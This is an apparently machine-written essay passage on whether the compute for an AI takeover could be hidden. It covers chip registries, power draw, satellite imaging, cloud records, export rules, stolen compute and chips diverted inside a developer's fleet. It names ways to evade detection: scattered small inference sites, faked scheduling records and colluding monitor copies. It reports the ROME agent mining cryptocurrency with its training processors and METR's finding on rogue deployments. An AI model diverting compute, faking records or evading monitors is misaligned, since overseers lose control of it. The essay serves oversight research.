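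New chips would be easier to track, because so few factories can make them. Astral Codex Ten compares the proposed rules to those for addictive medicines. Factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. This might make AI chips a few percent more expensive, according to the essay.

The remaining 1.5% would still be a lot of compute. In mid-2026 it would have been 600,000 H100e worldwide, one and a half times the reference share and nearly as much as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. By the start of 2029 it would be 3 million, based on the roughly 200 million H100e worldwide in the plan's scenario. If China had 10% to 15% of the total, its hidden part would be 300,000 to 450,000 H100e, a little less than the 500,000 that a secret project has in the team's detailed scenario. If the United States kept its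 current 72%, its hidden part would be almost 2.2 million, more than five times an absolute threshold of 400,000 H100e.

Smuggling also makes 98.5% look optimistic, at least for China. Inspectors can't trace smuggled chips through customer records, and about a third of China's compute may have been smuggled by the end of 2025. Even if inspectors had found every legal chip at that date, they would have had to find more than 95% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5%. The task gets easier as the total stock grows. Smuggling continued after 2025, but if it had stopped then and China had 20 to 30 million H100e by 2029, inspectors would need to find only about a third to a half of the old smuggled chips.

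The register would also leave out phones and laptops. The plan estimates that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which nobody could do secretly.

Registration would be a serious obstacle for an AI system trying to buy chips. Under Plan A, a company buying for such a system would need a license and would have to put the chips in an inspected data center. A register of chips would do much less against a system that already ran in a licensed data center, because every chip it used would be in its recorded location.

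## What a hidden data center would show in power demand and satellite images

A chip missing from the sales records still needs electricity when it runs, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Running the reference share of 400,000 H100e would take roughly 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. A single new site of that size would be hard to overlook, but the same chips would be much harder to notice if they were spread across many smaller sites or placed inside known data centers.

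### From chips to megawatts

OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts for its 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which gives a simple conversion:

1.9 gigawatts ÷ 1.74 million H100e ≈ 1.1 kilowatts per H100e

1.1 kilowatts × 400,000 H100e ≈ 440 megawatts

OpenAI's fleet mixed old and new chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a fleet of only Nvidia GB200s with the computing power of 400,000 H100e would need about 330 megawatts. The table repeats the calculation for other chips and for three sites, using Epoch AI's estimates. The last row comes from a projection in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

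| Basis | Watts per H100e | Power for 400,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s only | 1,470 | 590 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,270 | 510 MW |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1,090 | 440 MW |
| GB200s only | 840 | 330 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 810 | 320 MW |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 440 | 175 MW |

These figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20% to 50%, so a site with the reference share would draw about 0.4 to 0.65 gigawatts from the grid or from its own generators.

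Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare the 6 megawatts that 5,000 H100s need with the demand of about 5,500 American homes. At that rate, a single site drawing 440 megawatts would use as much power as about 400,000 homes. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts 10 gigawatts at roughly twice New York City's consumption, so the reference share with its overheads would use about a tenth as much power as the city.

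The reference share would need 0.03% to 0.05% of the roughly 1,300 gigawatts that American power plants can generate. Data centers of all kinds already use 4% to 5% of US electricity, so one more would not stand out in the national total. But the company that supplied the power would notice, because it would have to build the connection.

A site of this size wouldn't stand out much among AI data centers either. The 96 sites on Epoch AI's list average a little under 160 megawatts of computing equipment, but the largest have more than twice as much as the reference share needs. The capacity of the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On that trend, 400 megawatts would have been close to the world record in 2025.

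### A shrinking or a growing trace

How much power a takeover would need in future depends on whether the threshold is absolute or relative. Scher and Thiergart give 1.6-fold a year as the rate at which chips' work per watt improves. Epoch AI's projection for Omaha implies almost the same rate, since the site's power per H100e falls by a factor of 2.7 in two years. If the world stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, then starting from 0.4 gigawatts:

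power for a fixed 400,000 H100e after *t* years = 0.4 ÷ 1.6^*t*

power for a fixed 1% of the stock after *t* years = 0.4 × (2.5 ÷ 1.6)^*t*

After two years, the fixed amount of compute would need about 0.16 gigawatts of power, and the fixed share almost 1 gigawatt. Watching for large power users will therefore become less effective each year if a fixed amount of compute is enough for a takeover, but more effective if an attacker has to keep up with the defenders.

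### What analysts look for

A large AI data center needs equipment to bring in electricity and remove heat, and much of it stands outdoors. Grid power arrives at a substation, a gray lot of transformers and steel frames. Backup generators stand in rows along the building, and some sites have gas turbines with round exhaust stacks. The data hall is a very large building with a flat, pale roof. It resembles a warehouse, but has cooling equipment around it instead of loading docks.

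Cooling equipment is the most useful clue because its size depends on the electricity used inside. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units, and measure the fans and the area each unit covers. From this they estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which is close to the power the site can use. They then subtract the overheads and divide by the power needed per chip:

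H100e = total site power ÷ overhead factor ÷ watts per H100e

Photographs don't show how fast a fan is spinning, and TechSpot reports that this alone can change the power estimate by a factor of two. Epoch narrows the range with building permits, company announcements and regulatory filings. These documents often state a site's capacity directly, but the figure is reliable only if the owner reported it honestly.

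Satellites can also measure heat. Because a data center's chips run and need cooling all the time, its temperature may vary little during the day, while most buildings warm up and cool down. Scher and Thiergart rate both ordinary and infrared satellite images as highly feasible tools that governments could have ready within a year. They add that satellite data probably can't distinguish an AI data center from any other kind, and AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' electricity use when they wrote.

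### Two sites seen from orbit

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a research group best known for tracking nuclear weapons, published a detailed test of these methods, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and then examines Colossus 1 in Memphis.

A free satellite image of the Ajman site from October 14, 2024 shows its outline and the beginnings of a road, although each pixel is ten meters wide. Khazna, the company building the data center, announced the project the next day. A sharper image from May, more than five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards, but nothing in it suggested a data center.

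The images were more useful for checking Khazna's later statements. In April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame does not seem to have been nearly complete until August, unless Khazna was referring to something else. Khazna had also promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved the opening of the first phase to December 2026.

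A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the study, so someone already watching the site could have a year or more of warning.

The power estimates for Colossus 1 varied a lot in quality. One compared the sizes of substations in satellite images. The local utility had published an image that labeled two substations with their capacities, 8 and 150 megawatts. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility's own announcement matched this. The second substation was supplying 142 megawatts, so the error was about 5%. The method was this accurate only because the utility had published a figure to compare with.

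The estimate from cooling equipment was much rougher. Epoch AI's model gave 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. The range is even wider in chips. The site could hold anywhere from 90,000 to 500,000 H100e, assuming overheads of 20% to 50% and chips between the H100 and the GB200 in efficiency. An analyst could not have determined from cooling equipment alone whether a site like this held the reference share.

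Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, though xAI had permits for only 15 temporary ones. After public complaints the company began removing turbines, and an image from October shows 12. Colossus 1 was one of the most closely watched data centers in the world, yet it took a specially commissioned flight to find the extra turbines. According to the study, a satellite could have taken the same pictures.

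The Federation of American Scientists doesn't think satellite images are well suited to finding unknown data centers. The buildings can be too generic to recognize, clouds can block the view, and a recent sharp image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Both sites in the study were already famous, so the results don't provide much evidence about how often analysts would miss an unknown one. The images also don't show the chips, although pictures taken during construction can reveal where the rows of racks will go.

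### The compute at sites nobody lists

Even the best public list, kept by Epoch AI, leaves out most of the world's AI compute. The large sites on it held about a quarter of the total in March 2026 and 44% in September, after the list had grown to 86 sites. The other 56% was about 18 million H100e, or 45 times the reference share. Most of this compute isn't hidden for sinister reasons. Epoch finds sites mainly through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, so it tends to miss those that nobody has written about.

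Not seeing a new giant site is therefore weak evidence that no large share of compute has changed hands. The share could be at a site that isn't on the list, or at a listed site that has a new user. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, the site's cooling towers and substations didn't have to change.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can detect most data centers of 10,000 H100e, which use about 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to conceal them. Below that size, data centers quickly become much harder to distinguish from their neighbors.

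| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Sites needed for the reference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 40 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 400 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 4,000 |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is a single test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. But even a program that recognizes every data center could raise many false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country.

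A data center would also be hard to identify from electricity records. Its demand is high and steady day and night, which is unusual for an office building but normal for a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with about 10 gigawatts between them, the largest using up to 500 megawatts. A mine of that size uses as much power as the reference share would. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. Forty more would have increased that number by 3% to 12%.

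Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e if the owner is actively concealing them, though they consider the larger size difficult to hide. Their upper limit comes from ownership records instead of images. Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI could assign 15.7 million to particular companies. Much of the rest is probably traceable, which leaves about a million. A hidden cluster could therefore have at most two and a half times the reference share, and only if one owner had collected nearly all the untraced chips in one place.

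### What it would take to verify that nothing is hidden

Governments could do more than private researchers, especially if they agreed to inspect each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, examines how one state could check that another has no undeclared AI data centers. Its definition of a data center covers any collection of thousands of high-end chips under one actor's control, even if the chips are in many places.

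Baker and colleagues think satellite images and public information can point to suspicious sites for inspectors to visit, but that a determined state could get around this. They put more trust in tracking chips from the factory to the end of their lives, in security features built into chips or servers, and in information from whistleblowers, employees questioned by inspectors, or an intelligence agency's sources. These methods can work for scattered chips as well as for a single large site.

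Baker and colleagues don't give a probability of catching a hidden site. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified and think states could eventually become confident that others were complying. But they expect that states could currently get around the technical methods. The methods that rely on people are ready to use, but their effectiveness is "unclear" because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

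This matters more when the owner of the hidden compute is an AI system. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, any of whom could have leaked information about it. A misaligned system could do most of that work itself. It would still need people to build the site, connect the power and repair the machines, but they might not realize that anything was wrong with the data center.

Much work remains, and little of it has begun. Baker and colleagues list open problems in designing secure chips, making tamper-proof enclosures and building monitoring devices. Other experts would then have to try to break the results. Baker and colleagues mention two sums from philanthropic funds: $4.1 million in grants for one major approach in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced for related hardware in 2025. The chips in the reference share would cost about 2,000 times as much as the 2024 grants.

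Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't currently verify rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They judge that states can't yet detect and respond to an AI emergency, but might be able to after those five years. An AI takeover would be that kind of emergency. They also think that, without the other state's cooperation, satellites and spying reveal only the broad shape of its activities, such as its investment in power and compute.

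### Training and inference across many small sites

A developer could also spread a training run over many small groups of chips connected by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a large run of this kind would almost certainly be discovered if governments had adopted MIRI's proposed treaty. The post adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to the treaty's registration limit of 16 H100e. In MIRI's simulations of training over the internet, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many separate groups of chips.

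The total would be tens of thousands of groups, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. If each group has an independent chance *p* of leading someone to report it, then for *n* groups:

chance that nobody reports anything = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The reference share would make up 25,000 groups of 16 H100e. If each group had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of being discovered, the whole operation would stay secret less than 1% of the time. The treaty would also reward whistleblowers and allow surprise inspections, and governments would have located most chips at the start. MIRI concludes that secrecy would be highly unlikely. The calculation supports this for a run of that size, provided that investigators could use one discovered group to find the others.

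MIRI's argument is about training, and part of it doesn't hold for inference. Groups of chips that train one model together must keep exchanging adjustments to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of adjustments at two bytes each is 2 terabytes. Sending that takes about 11 minutes at 25 gigabits a second, the connection speed at which the treaty treats separate machines as one cluster. Researchers have found ways to send less, but the traffic is still heavy, and it links the groups to each other.

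Copies of a trained model need to exchange only text. At the rates estimated earlier for Kimi K2.6, 16 H100e could run about 320 copies, each writing 35 tokens a second. Their combined output would be about 0.4 megabits a second, roughly 1/60,000 of the treaty's limit. If everything they read also arrived over the same connection, they would need about 10 megabits a second, which many homes have. Scher and Thiergart use this difference between running and training a model in one of their proposals, which would restrict the connections between groups of chips so that the chips could serve users but not take part in a large training run.

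Inference also has no minimum size. A training run is of little use until it is finished, so anyone who wants a leading model has to gather a great many chips first. A group of chips running copies can do useful work from the first day, even on its own. MIRI's point about the number of technicians still applies to a system that needed the whole reference share in small groups, but it is much weaker for a system that needed only 1% of that, or 250 groups. At the same 1-in-5,000 chance, all 250 groups would stay secret about 95% of the time.

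The memory limit offers some protection against inference. At four bits per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of at most about 2.5 trillion parameters, and fewer once the data that running copies store is included. A larger model would need a cluster big enough to require registration. But Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, so it would fit easily.

All of this assumes a treaty that no government has signed. Today, a technician who found 16 AI chips in a back room would normally have nothing to report, because owning them is legal in most places and nobody has to register them.

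## What rented, stolen and already assigned compute would show in accounts and logs

An AI system could get compute without anyone buying chips or building a data center for it, by renting machines from a cloud company, using stolen accounts, or diverting chips its developer already uses. Cloud companies know who rents their machines and how much each customer uses, but they share so little of this information that public estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent range from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. If a misaligned system diverted its developer's chips, even the cloud company's records would look normal.

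### What a cloud company knows about its customers

Renting the reference share of 400,000 H100e would cost about $26 million a day at the mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100e-hour, or $9.6 billion a year, which is more than half of what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025. A provider that rented this much to one customer would know about it.

Cloud providers charge for what each customer uses. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan point out that this ordinary billing already lets providers monitor and limit each customer's compute. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) list other records a provider could use.

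| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes |
| The order | Number and type of machines, length of the rental | Yes |
| The cluster | Traffic between machines, data coming in and going out, electricity | Yes, to look after the equipment |
| The chips | How busy the processors and memory are | Some do |
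| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, for privacy |

An investigator could often use these records to tell training from inference. Machines in a large training run normally exchange data only with each other, while a chatbot service constantly exchanges text with its users. But the records wouldn't show whose goals the inference served, so someone would have to look at the work itself to find out.

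Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, though they have the technical ability to do so. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Tan, 2026), adds that American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad.

### What the law requires providers to check

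Until November 2026, American export controls did not stop a data center from renting chips to a company that couldn't legally buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, had said since 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

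The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19. A seller now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data center if it knows the data center will supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that later starts serving such companies also needs a license, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

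Sellers and data centers also have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. The agency issued the rule days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. His resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose missing chips make up a large part of the known smuggling cases.

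Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit for "significant" as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790,000,000 of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the limit is roughly 760 H100e. Data centers that work together over a network count as one. The reference share is more than 500 times the limit.

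However, a misaligned system could easily fall outside the rule, because a customer's size matters only if the customer or its parent company is based in one of the listed countries. As with a purchase, an American firm acting for an AI system could truthfully answer every question about its ownership.

The other American proposals are also aimed at foreign customers. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, but the rule had not taken effect when ChinaTalk published its estimate of China's compute in 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. It would also cover data centers inside the United States, which the current controls hardly cover because a sale between American companies isn't an export. A third proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers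 voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

A 2023 executive order came closer to covering a domestic AI system, because it required companies of any nationality to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Stricter rules could also make some activity harder to see. Tan notes that US intelligence may be able to see what Chinese companies are building when they use American clouds, and could lose that view if the companies moved to other providers. Cloud companies would do most of the checking, since the export agency is already struggling to enforce the controls on hardware, according to government auditors.

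### Finding one training run in several accounts

A legal limit on training runs is not much use if a customer can split one run among several accounts or providers. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each below the amount a bank must report. They argue that cloud companies could probably detect compute structuring with records they mostly already have.

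Their method starts with the provider sorting workloads by total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. The provider classifies a workload as training if it exceeds the limits on all three, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. They suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations if the legal limit is 10^26, because several smaller workloads may belong to one training run.

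The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious workloads over every possible stretch of time. It counts workloads together if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

The speed limit is there because a run broken into consecutive pieces still needs as many operations per second as an unbroken one, if it is to finish on time. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a leading model took at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date:

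10^26 operations ÷ 3 years ≈ 10^18 operations per second

About 1,300 H100e can do that at 40% of their peak speed. A customer with the reference share would have 300 times as much compute and would exceed the limit whatever it was doing. Every large AI company would exceed it too, so the inspectors would still have to work out which of them were hiding something.

Seferis and Fist also consider customers who disguise training as something else. They argue that a disguise can only add activity, because the run still needs the same operations and bandwidth. This is persuasive if the limits are set correctly, but the limits would have to keep falling as algorithms improve. At the standard rate of a threefold efficiency gain each year, a run of 10^26 operations would need only about 4 × 10^24 after three years.

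In the paper, Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions and don't experiment on real accounts. They say the workload records that some cloud companies have published don't represent the training of leading models. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can host such a training run and that these providers report large workloads to each other or to a central body. That reporting exists only in part, and extending it across the United States, Europe and China would be more a political problem than a technical one.

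Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method would fail: training that needs almost no communication between sites. Researchers have reduced this communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters, on four servers with eight H100s each. Seferis and Fist doubt that this works for leading models, and think even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave enough traffic to detect.

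For a takeover, the bigger limitation is that the method is designed to detect training, whereas copies of an existing system exchange very little data. A provider could still notice a single large account, but the test for linked workloads would be little help in identifying many small ones.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies' use of foreign clouds is the best available test of how well outsiders can measure rented compute. Several known deals are large. According to Tan, the Shanghai startup INF Tech used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 more. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals total about 43,000 H100e, or a little over a tenth of the reference share.

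In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that the total is between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower limit is based on rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, subtracting the compute that American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and further deductions leave 9 million.

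| Estimate | H100e | Share of 20 million sold | Multiple of the reference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, reported rentals | 670,000 | 3.4% | 1.7 |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1,026,000 | 5.1% | 2.6 |
| King, everything rentable | 9 million | 45% | 22.5 |

The upper limit would be right only if Chinese companies rented every available chip, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit. ChinaTalk's simulation added up likely sizes for known projects, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The most uncertain project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The two estimates are close, but both rely on public reports about the same market, so they could share gaps.

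Chinese companies seem able to use this compute for large training runs. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk suggests that the delay in sending data over such a long distance probably prevents large runs, but a reader objected that distance isn't much of a barrier to training.

Most of these rentals were legal. Tan wrote in May 2026 that they were "not clandestine or illicit" and would have been lawful even in data centers inside the United States. Many now need a license under the November rule. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

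Legal rentals are about as hard to measure as smuggling. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips spans a factor of about five and a half, while King's upper and lower limits for rentals are a factor of 13 apart, though outer limits are naturally wider than a 90% range. The rental customers signed contracts, often for five to seven years, but the total is unknown, mainly because providers don't publish their part of it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

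This uncertainty is about a whole country's total, so it doesn't show that one customer could rent 400,000 H100e without its provider knowing. But it does show that a closely watched group of companies can use more than the reference share while the US government, as far as King knows, has no figure from the providers. A government could fix much of this by requiring providers to report.

### Stolen compute

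Criminals have stolen cloud compute for years, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. In a 2021 report, Google examined 50 recently hacked accounts on its cloud and found that intruders had used 86% of them for mining. Thieves now also steal access to AI models. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2024 that one such theft could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

There seems to be no good estimate of how much compute is stolen worldwide, but the known cases are tiny compared with a large AI developer's compute. At the October 2026 price, $46,000 a day would rent about 700 H100e. A thief would need to steal that much from about 570 victims at once to reach the reference share.

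The victim usually finds out from a bill or a security alert. Charles Parks of Nebraska pleaded guilty to fraudulently obtaining $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies, which he used to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors said the companies had questioned him about his unusual usage and unpaid bills. That $3.5 million would pay for 400,000 H100e for a little over three hours.

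These cases come from victims who noticed the theft, so we can't use them to estimate how much goes unnoticed. But the size of the bill limits how much theft could stay hidden. For the reference share, somebody would have to pay an extra $26 million a day, or a provider would have to go without that income. A theft of a few dozen chips from a company with a large cloud budget would be much easier to overlook.

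An AI agent has already misused compute in this way. A team at Alibaba trained the agent, ROME, to carry out programming and other computer tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach the company's internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

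The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred across training runs, they compared the times of the alerts with records of ROME's activity. The suspicious traffic matched episodes in which ROME was using its tools and running code. ROME had diverted some of the processors meant for its training to cryptocurrency mining, although nobody had told it to and its tasks didn't require it.

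ROME's developers treated the mining as a side effect of training by trial and error, and it is not evidence that the agent wanted power. Its discovery depended on two kinds of records. The firewall detected forbidden traffic, which could have come from anyone, and only the developers' own logs connected that traffic to the agent.

### Compute the system already has

ROME misused chips that its developer had set aside for it, so it did not have to steal an account or rent compute. A misaligned system deployed across a leading developer's fleet would also have chips already assigned to it, and far more of them, since each of the five largest American developers already used more than the reference share at the end of 2025.

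If such a system diverted 400,000 H100e to its own purposes, it would need no new chips or buildings. The data centers would draw about as much electricity as before, because a busy chip uses power whatever it is calculating.

The cloud company's records wouldn't help much either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from other companies, which keep accounts of it, but those accounts would show a well-known customer that had passed every identity check and was using and paying for the machines it had ordered. Neither training nor inference would look unusual, because the developer normally does both. Only the purpose of the work would have changed, and providers don't record that.

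The developer has better information. Its scheduling software records which job runs on which chips and who requested it. Its billing system records how much text the models produced for customers. A developer could compare these records with the size of its fleet:

unexplained compute = chips running − chips serving customers − chips on approved research

This kind of accounting works only if the unexplained compute is larger than the errors in the other figures. Diverting 1% of the world stock at the end of 2025 would have taken 11% of OpenAI's fleet, so accounts accurate to within 5% would have revealed it. If a takeover needed only a small fixed amount, such as 2,000 H100e (a hundredth of that diversion), OpenAI would have had to account for its chips to within about 0.1%, which would be very hard in a fleet where researchers constantly start, stop and repeat experiments.

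The comparison also depends on the records being accurate. Karnofsky's scenario includes AI systems that fake them to appear hard at work. A developer could keep some of the records on machines its AI systems can't change, and check them against the cloud company's separate count of running chips.

Even perfect accounts would not reveal a model that misused its assigned work. If it wrote the software its developer had asked for but wrote it to serve another goal, every chip would still be on an approved job. To detect this, someone would have to examine the work itself, and there is far too much of it for people to read. OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, or roughly 14 trillion words. Reading them all would take about 120 million people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

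Developers therefore have to rely on samples, automatic alerts and other AI models for most of the monitoring. Models can read quickly enough, but a copy of the misaligned system might share its goals, and using another developer's model would mean showing a competitor the company's private work.

Outsiders learn what the logs contain only if the developer lets them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's staff access to their best internal models' raw reasoning and to private information about monitoring, but any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR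 expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.
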